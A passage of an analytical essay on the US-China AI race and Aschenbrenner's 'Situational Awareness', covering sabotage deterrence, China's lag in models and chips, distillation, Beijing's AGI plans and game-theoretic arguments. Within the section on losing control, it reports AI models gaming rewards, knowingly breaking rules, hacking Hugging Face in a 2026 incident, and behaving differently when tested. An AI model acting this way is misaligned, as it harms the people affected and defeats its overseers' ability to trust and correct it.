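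Mazarr doubts that the threat behind MAIM is believable. He and two RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which a government should attack. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, and a mistake could start a war. Mazarr adds that deterrence held during the Cold War because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the plan also requires each country to know how far the other's AI has advanced, which is harder than the plan's supporters admit.

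Other critics doubt that sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND note that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it destroyed, so it may as well carry on. David Abecassis worries that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a country with rivals only months behind could pull far enough ahead to dominate them.

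Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years. They also argue that sabotage can help without stopping a project, since a government that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research. They answer the charge that the lines are vague by saying that vague threats often work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. They say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are probably right about that, but it does not follow that a standing threat to attack makes the race safer.

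Governments may not be frightened enough to attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that an obvious intelligence explosion could change policymakers' minds. A government could therefore start a war over a decisive advantage that was never going to exist. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a danger in itself. They recommend making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

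Russia matters even though it is weak in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state in its position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, an American sprint to stay ahead of China could make Russia more dangerous. Ranking states only by their chance of winning the race would leave out this risk.

### What the AI progress of 2026 adds

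The past year supports the first step of Aschenbrenner's argument, that AI can do research of the highest quality. In November 2026 AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In July Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack, which took the model 60 hours and about $100,000.

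The HAWK result is also the closest of these to a military capability, because armed forces depend on secure communications. It shows that AI can find a weakness much faster than human reviewers did. But HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, which was easy because nobody had deployed it. A navy could not replace the codes on all its ships so quickly.

AI is also speeding up AI research. Rendall and colleagues think the large role of coding agents may be an early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion would be much faster, but he expected it only after AI had automated AI researchers' jobs, which has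 not happened yet. The research group Epoch AI asked two leading models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One model achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent.

None of this work involved finding a submarine or building an interceptor. In mathematics and programming, an AI system can check an answer quickly and try again thousands of times. To test whether it can track every enemy submarine at once, a navy needs equipment at sea and an opponent trying to hide, and it may get only one real attempt. The results of 2026 make it more likely that some country will soon have much better research than its rivals, but they are weak evidence that it could disarm a nuclear power.

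## Is China racing, and how far behind is it?

Even if superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, China poses that danger only if it could build such a system and is trying to. Aschenbrenner argued that it could, by outbuilding the United States and stealing from American labs. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the American leaders. There is much less evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first.

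### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually express the gap in months. They take a leading Chinese model, find the American model that reached the same score earlier, and count the time between the two releases. Using an index that combines the results of many tests, Epoch AI found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that the Chinese lag had varied between 4 and 14 months.

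The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on a scale much like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model succeeds half the time, a model 400 points higher succeeds about 91 per cent of the time. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

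Other estimates cover narrower abilities or use other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes hacking results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) at length in his newsletter (Clark (2026), *Import AI 465*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* repeated the exercise in the autumn with Epoch AI's data. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covered an estimate by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The most recent general estimates come from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

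| Source | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
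| AISI, in Clark | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight models | About 4 months |
| Barry | November 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | December 2026 | Best Chinese models on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk | December 2026 | General ability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not form a clear trend, because they measure different things. Several compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches the split between Chinese and American models. Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, but Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen3-Max, and OpenAI has released the weights of a few of its models. Still, the estimates of about four months all date from May to September 2026, and those since November are six or seven months. Tom's Hardware's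 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the US lead at only 3 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. A DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best. But when a test has become easy for every strong model, similar scores can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 within two points of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. On PortBench, where models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 passed 42 per cent of the hidden checks and Mythos Preview passed 80 per cent.

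PortBench is also a private test, so developers cannot train on its questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, while CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a test of its own. Estimates that rely on public tests therefore probably overrate Chinese models. They also cover only released models, so they miss any stronger ones that American labs are holding back.

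A model a few months behind the best can still do harm. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a model from Moonshot, another Beijing company, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, work that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, but many small organisations have almost none.

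The same gap in months can also become a larger gap in ability. If American models start to improve twice as fast, a six-month lead will represent twice as much progress. Aschenbrenner's warning that a short lead could be decisive depends on this, and so does the argument that China will find it harder to keep up.

### Chips, power and money

China's main weakness is compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, and 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 to one. Chinese developers have still trained capable models with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

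Parrack argues that an advantage in chips will matter more as AI improves, because a country with more chips can run more automated researchers and experiments at once. This follows from Aschenbrenner's reasoning, in which the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips.

China could pool its chips in a single project while American companies compete with one another. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China and five American companies shared it equally, each would still have 1.8 times as much as the whole of China. If it had 16 times as much, each would have 3.2 times as much. In practice, some American companies would have less than an equal share and could fall behind a pooled Chinese project. But pooling would take chips away from the Chinese factories, offices and apps that use AI now.

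In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China could overcome this weakness, partly because it could already make 7-nanometre chips. He was right that Chinese chips would be good enough to use, since Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems around its Ascend processors. But China has had difficulty making enough of them. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), consultant Paul Triolo said that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. Moonshot and Alibaba have relied heavily on Nvidia chips in data centres outside China.

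In November 2026 the US government began to require licences for much of that overseas computing. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access, according to a person with knowledge of its operations quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year but may now not do so until 2027. These accounts come from anonymous sources, but they agree with the view of Triolo, who calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

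The essay's claim about electricity has held up better, though electricity matters less than Aschenbrenner expected. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's power, and that no amount of power can replace missing chips and memory. Cheap power helps a country run less efficient chips, but so far China has outbuilt the United States in power stations but not in computing clusters.

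Chinese AI companies also have much less money. Z.ai has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. These comparisons leave out what giants such as Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits, as well as government money, which is hard to count from outside. China has plenty of talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there. But Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

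China can compete as a close follower. The evidence that it could overtake the United States by building more is weak and has grown weaker since the new restrictions.

### Copying and theft

Aschenbrenner worried about theft, but most of the public evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. That developer gets a large sample of the stronger model's answers, but not the model itself.

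In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance, which it credits to changes in the model's architecture.

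Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, so their word alone would not settle the matter, but Reuters' reporting supports them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian news report. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot also told Reuters that stronger safeguards against distillation had slowed both companies, which would be unlikely if they were not distilling. One of them said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta instead.

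ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if it could not follow closely behind American labs. The article compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying in the leader's slipstream. Besides using distillation, Chinese labs read American research, adopt efficiency gains that someone else has already proved, and train on some of the same specialised data. None of that is espionage, and better security at American labs would stop only some of it. A cyclist who drafts often wins the final sprint, but a Chinese lab would need enough chips to do the same.

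In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while involved with companies in China. There is much less public evidence of the theft Aschenbrenner feared most, that of a leading model's weights, though a successful theft might stay secret. If a lab with little compute suddenly matched the best American models, that would be a strong sign of stolen weights. The Chinese models of 2026 have come out months after the leading American ones and scored lower, as distilled models would be expected to.

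### What Beijing's plans say about AGI

In its 2017 *New Generation AI Development Plan*, China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan measured much of this by the size of the industry, with a target of 1 trillion yuan in annual output for core AI businesses. Many American officials trace their fear of losing an AI race to this document.

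The government's more recent AI+ initiative doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through the economy, partly to make up for an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI. It commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without choosing a path or a date. The Chinese term for AGI is less dramatic than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that benefit a country through wide use.

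Transformer also found no concerted government move to bring China's compute under central control, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. American companies own far more chips than anyone in China, so if the government were racing, it would be odd to leave the Chinese supply scattered among rival firms.

Published plans are imperfect evidence, because a government would leave out a secret weapons programme like the Manhattan Project. But China's government uses its plans to tell local officials, banks and state companies what to support, so the plans are a fairly good guide to where most of the effort goes.

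Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks Chinese developers are competing in several other races at once, for efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", which includes putting AI into robots and machines. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. More chips would not change much if Chinese leaders prefer cheap, useful models to superintelligence. But if they have settled for cheap models because they cannot get enough chips, their priorities could shift as soon as Huawei can supply enough.

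### The race as a "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea of a race between the United States and China towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He can accept that the two countries compete over chips, models and customers, but he denies that Beijing is racing to build a technology that it expects to give it lasting dominance. He calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. If Washington treats AI as a contest for dominance, Chinese leaders may conclude that they have to enter it.

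The evidence for the last step is mostly anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant told a meeting there that the wording made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One participant's remark cannot show how Chinese leaders think, but the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require hostile intent on either side.

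Chinese companies' behaviour fits the thesis less well. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will get there. One is Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing and thinks AI must first learn to act in the physical world. But the companies' plans look a lot like American ones. Z.ai wanted to train a model of about 3 trillion parameters, four times the size of the one it released in November. Moonshot arranged a $150 million deal for Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, then dropped it. These companies have been efficient partly out of necessity, and they try to scale up when they can get the chips.

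The US intelligence community also judges that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. That is consistent with the 2017 plan, and American agencies may have secret evidence that goes further. Outsiders see little of Chinese military research, so the lack of any visible state project is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in a more open country. A secret project would still need a great many chips. Private Chinese companies are short of chips, and the simplest explanation is that China makes too few and the United States has cut off access to many foreign ones. The state could instead be quietly taking chips for a secret project, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

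Ó hÉigeartaigh is therefore largely right about the Chinese government, as far as outsiders can tell. His claim is weaker if "China" includes its companies, which are trying to catch up with American labs and would be glad to pass them.

### Leading in AI and racing to superintelligence

Arguments over China's intent often go wrong by treating "leading in AI" as a single aim. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. China could lead in industrial robots, in downloads of open-weight models or in the share of its factories that use AI while its best model stayed six months behind. That could meet a good part of its 2030 goal. By contrast, a government that saw superintelligence as the single prize would neglect other uses of AI to reach it a few months sooner.

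The two aims overlap. A country that wants AI in every factory will build chip plants, data centres and power stations and train many engineers, and it could later use all of them for a sprint. This is the best reason to keep watching China even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about its present policy. But the build-up would look the same whether or not a sprint followed, so it cannot show that Beijing has decided on one.

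In the invented example of two hostile states, the ranking depended on the chance that State B would use its future weapon. Evidence that China is not trying to build such a weapon lowers that chance, particularly over the next two years. It does not lower the chance of a blockade of Taiwan or the risk from hackers who download a Chinese model as good as an American one was six months earlier.

### What would show that Beijing had changed course

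The clearest sign that China is racing would be a government order moving chips from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies into one programme. Transformer looked for such an order and did not find one. Chinese companies and their customers would notice at once, because some services would slow down or disappear. A very large new cluster would probably be visible too.

Changes in policy documents would be weaker evidence, but still useful. A plan that set a date and a budget for AGI would differ sharply from one that promises to explore paths towards it. Orders that stopped leading researchers from travelling or publishing would also be informative. If Chinese labs all stopped releasing the weights of their best models, the government might have begun to treat the weights as strategic secrets, or the companies might equally have needed to make money, which they find hard to do with products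 they give away.

The strongest evidence about China's capability would be progress it could not have copied. If a Chinese lab were the first to reach some new ability, or if the gap kept closing after American companies had blocked distillation, there would be serious doubt about the theory that China depends on following. A long training run on Huawei chips that produced a model near the frontier would remove the main limit on a sprint. Triolo's critical year should provide some of this evidence. A speech about leading the world in AI would add very little, because Chinese leaders have been making that promise since 2017.

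## Would an American lead make the world safer?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence first for two reasons, both of which would matter even if China were not racing yet. He fears that a Chinese victory could make dictatorship permanent, and he thinks a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the technology safe. His critics answer that trying to get ahead creates its own dangers, some as bad as those he wants to avoid.

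### The fear of permanent dictatorship

The case against the Chinese Communist Party rests on its record. Situational Awareness lists the detention of Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, the censorship of text messages, police hauling in families when a child overseas attends a protest, and the party's reverence for Mao Zedong, whose rule killed 40 to 80 million people by the estimates Aschenbrenner quotes. The party does all this with human officials, and superintelligence could give it robot police and near-perfect lie detection.

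Besides arguing that American values are better, Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what the right values are, so he wants societies that can experiment, compete and correct their errors. A dictatorship that nobody could remove would make its errors permanent. Someone who dislikes much of American policy could accept this argument.

The party's record mostly shows how it treats people it already rules. It is weaker evidence of what the party would do with power over other countries, apart from Taiwan, which it openly means to take. The party may also repress people because it fears losing power, in which case it would have less reason to do so once superintelligence had made it secure. But if it kept repressing people anyway, nobody could do anything about it.

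Another objection accepts the danger but holds that it does not come only from China. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if superintelligence lets one state overpower all the others, it also lets the few people who control it overpower everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup in Washington far more likely. Aschenbrenner shares this worry about company bosses, but he relies on courts, laws and elections to restrain a government project. Katzke and Futerman reply that we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, so an AI system would likewise have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. A hurried, secret project is poorly suited to working out how to make it do so.

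Katzke and Futerman want to compare a race with an arrangement in which nobody wins. A defender of racing can say that American institutions still offer better odds than a one-party state. That is a good reason to prefer an American winner to a Chinese one, but not to prefer a race to such an arrangement.

### What a lead is supposed to buy

Aschenbrenner's other reason is that a longer lead would leave more time for safety. With a lead of two months, he argues, the United States would have no margin for safety. It would rush through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's, and both countries would repeatedly invent weapons that upset deterrence. Even a narrow victory might be ruinous. With a lead of two years, the leading country could use part of it for safety, either by taking the six-month delay he thinks may be needed or by moving a large share of its chips from making AI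 more capable to making it safe.

The lead would also give Washington the bargaining power for the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer a beaten China. He models it on nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build bombs. American military power backed the offer, and Aschenbrenner thinks no other approach has been shown to work.

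The two-year lead that "Situational Awareness" describes does not exist. Recent estimates put Chinese models six or seven months behind American ones, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could no longer follow American labs closely, which would leave a lead of seven or eight months after the same pause. Chip restrictions may lengthen the lead, but nobody has shown how it would reach two years.

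The current American lead is also split among several companies, so a company that paused would lose ground to its American rivals before it lost any to China. Aschenbrenner expected a single government project to solve this problem, but the government has not created one. Companies can still give up some of their lead voluntarily. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

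A country can lengthen its lead by working faster or by slowing its rivals, which it can do by protecting its research and restricting chip sales. Much of the criticism of racing applies only to working faster. Better security lengthens a lead without requiring anyone to skip safety tests, so someone who opposes racing can still support this part of Aschenbrenner's programme.

### Being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control

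Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would bring three dangers. The simplest is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win. Those who think the United States must race will answer that a country that refuses to race can be overtaken too. That answer is strong if China is going to race anyway, but much weaker if an American sprint would cause China to start.

War is the next danger. Governments can count a rival's missiles and aircraft, but they have no good way to measure its AI, so two governments could both expect to win a war. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. A state that was falling behind might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. A race would also raise tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's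 advanced chips.

The danger of war weakens the claim that a lead would give the United States more time, because it might have to spend that time fighting. Aschenbrenner expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at the start, and he sees a real chance that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war. He proposes offering China a deal as soon as the outcome is clear, partly to avoid a last-ditch attack on Western projects. But China may see the outcome coming before it receives the offer, and it would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that could soon disarm it.

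The third danger is that people lose control of AI altogether. Developers struggle to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. They train models with rewards, and a capable model can find unintended ways to earn them. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules in this way, citing, among other sources, investigations of a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently as a result. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

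Racing makes this problem harder because it shortens the time for research on control and draws people and chips away from it. It also leads to secrecy, which makes public debate difficult, and rivals stop working together on safety. When several projects each judge for themselves whether a system is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Rendall and colleagues borrow a Cold War comparison from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the phrase "better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

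Aschenbrenner agrees that losing control would be a disaster and sees that as a reason to want a lead. He would say that one careful leader is safer than two evenly matched rivals. This holds if the leader slows down. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. A defender can fairly reply that a later administration might care more, and that a government indifferent to safety would not sign a good treaty either. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the government in power at the critical moment using its lead as he describes, and he expects that moment within a few years.

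### The Manhattan Trap

Many critics of the race doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman assume that it would be, and that governments are rational, care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean. They argue that, on these assumptions, racing defeats its own purpose.

A rival that understood the stakes might attack an American project before it was finished, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect. The United States could escape this risk only in one of three situations:

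- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would do. Then they are not racing, and there is no need to race them.
- It hides the project. That is unlikely to work, given the size of the data centres and the number of people involved.
- Its rivals hold back from attacking because they think they can win. Then the race is close, and nobody has time for safety.

Spying creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal American research, the United States will not get far ahead, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

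Their argument about control works in the same way. A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the army of the country that built it. They think a first mover would gain a decisive advantage only if progress were extremely fast, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But very fast progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. So Aschenbrenner's premise that the lead is decisive undermines his premise that it leaves time for safety.

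A defender's best answer to Katzke and Futerman is that governments come to understand the stakes slowly and at different speeds, whereas their argument treats governments as either aware or unaware. Aschenbrenner expects China to start late and then compete hard. The United States could therefore build a lead while its officials understand the stakes and Chinese leaders only half believe them. This is plausible, but the plan would then depend on Beijing staying complacent while the United States builds some of the largest industrial sites in the world and its president talks about winning.

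Katzke and Futerman also deny that a race is inevitable. People who think it is usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. They think superintelligence is closer to a trust dilemma, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here with the American payoff first:

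| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone is worth only 2 to the United States, because the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Even imperfect inspections could give Washington that much confidence.

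The result depends on the payoffs, and a defender of racing would choose different ones. Suppose that holding back while China races means permanent subjection, worth −50 instead of 0. Washington would then need to be about 86 per cent sure that China would also hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone is worth 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice whatever China does. The fear of permanent dictatorship therefore supports racing in two ways, because it increases both the danger of trusting China and the value of winning. The fear of losing control weakens the case for racing because it lowers the value of winning.

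*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Such models show that agreement could be rational, but they cannot show what Chinese and American leaders think the payoffs are.

Inspection is a separate difficulty. Arms control often fails because the access needed to prove that a state is complying would also reveal its military secrets. Treaties work best when inspectors can tell the forbidden technology from civilian uses and when it is not widely used in the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. This looks less certain now than when they wrote in December 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their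 general-purpose models to millions of customers, so inspectors would have to decide when an ordinary product had become a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement might therefore gain years, as Aschenbrenner's lead is meant to, without solving the problem permanently.

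### Deregulation in the name of the race

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead in the AI race. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That May, the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, after supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The measure did not become law.

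Abiri argues that giving up rules for speed makes sense only if speed brings a lasting lead, rules slow companies down, and the extra speed adds more to security than the rules did. He denies all three. He cites figures in which the gap in performance between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He says that companies often find clear rules helpful because uncertainty about liability discourages investment, and that environmental standards helped to create Tesla and BYD. He also argues that without oversight, AI would make propaganda and biological weapons easier to produce for everyone, including America's enemies.

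The closing gap in test scores is his weakest evidence, since the lead has been more stable when measured in months. His claim about innovation may be true of only some rules. A duty to report incidents is a small burden, while a six-month safety review would use up most of a company's lead over China.

Abiri's argument is stronger against politicians who use the race to oppose rules than against Aschenbrenner, who asks for much stricter security and for government control. Situational Awareness distinguishes "good caution" from unreasonable regulation and delay. But Aschenbrenner wants to build a lead now and use it for safety later. If the race argument persuades governments to remove the rules, a country may not have the laws or inspectors it needs to slow down when the time comes.

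### Securitisation

In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. It requires a speaker with authority and an audience that accepts the claim. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates securitisation with an imaginary power station near a border. If its smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody expects that country to bomb it. If a missile kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility. The responses differ because the missile counts as a matter of security and the smoke does not, even though the smoke kills more people.

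Deogin draws on Nathan Sears, a political scientist whose 2023 doctoral thesis studied ten possible threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that the great powers tended to fail when they treated a danger as a matter of national survival instead of human survival. In the 1940s they could not agree on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. They had at least partial success with the ozone hole and biological weapons. Deogin argues that "Situational Awareness" clearly treats AI as a matter of national survival, noting that it mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times.

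The most direct objection to the idea of using a lead to slow down is that, to create a government project, leaders would have to convince the public and the security services that national survival depends on winning, and later tell the same people that it was safe to slow down. After years in a race, a government may not notice or admit that it is far enough ahead to stop. The Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb programme had failed, and in the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

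Stephen Clare, replying below the post, objected that Deogin treats the matter as a choice between narratives and ignores incentives. Aschenbrenner thinks countries will compete because a few months' lead could be decisive, not because someone described AI badly. Clare also pointed out that Aschenbrenner cares about national security as a means of protecting everyone's future. Clare's point about incentives also applies to Sears's cases. No country gained a military advantage from the ozone hole, which probably made it easier to treat as a common problem. Biological weapons did have military uses, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972 but secretly kept a large programme, the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner predicts. Still, Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner is far too dismissive of international cooperation.

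### Does talk of a race create one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry that talk of a race could draw China into one also applies to Aschenbrenner's essay. Richard Hanania, a political commentator, raised the same concern in the title of a review, *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*. Deogin adds that "Situational Awareness" helps bring about the government project it claims only to predict.

Aschenbrenner's defenders can reply that Beijing judges the United States by its AI capabilities rather than by essays. He expected China's leaders to notice yearly leaps in AI, early automation of programming, and trillion-dollar computing clusters, much as he expected American leaders to. On this view, Beijing could learn everything in the essay by using the models.

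The reply is convincing about the essay, but less so about what presidents say and governments do. A Chinese official trying to judge what Washington would do with superintelligence will pay attention to the White House's announcement that it seeks dominance and to Trump's statement, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The limits on chip sales also suggest that Washington seeks dominance, although it has weakened that message by allowing some advanced chips into China.

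By December 2026, Beijing had seen both the official talk of a race and the leaps in AI capability, but it had not begun any sprint that outsiders could detect. This counts against the critics' fear that the talk would quickly provoke a sprint and against Aschenbrenner's expectation that the leaps in capability would, though either could still prove right. China's leaders have visibly started talking to the United States about AI.

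### The talks of 2026

Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" because he expected each side to be tempted to cheat. The contacts of 2026 tested part of this prediction.

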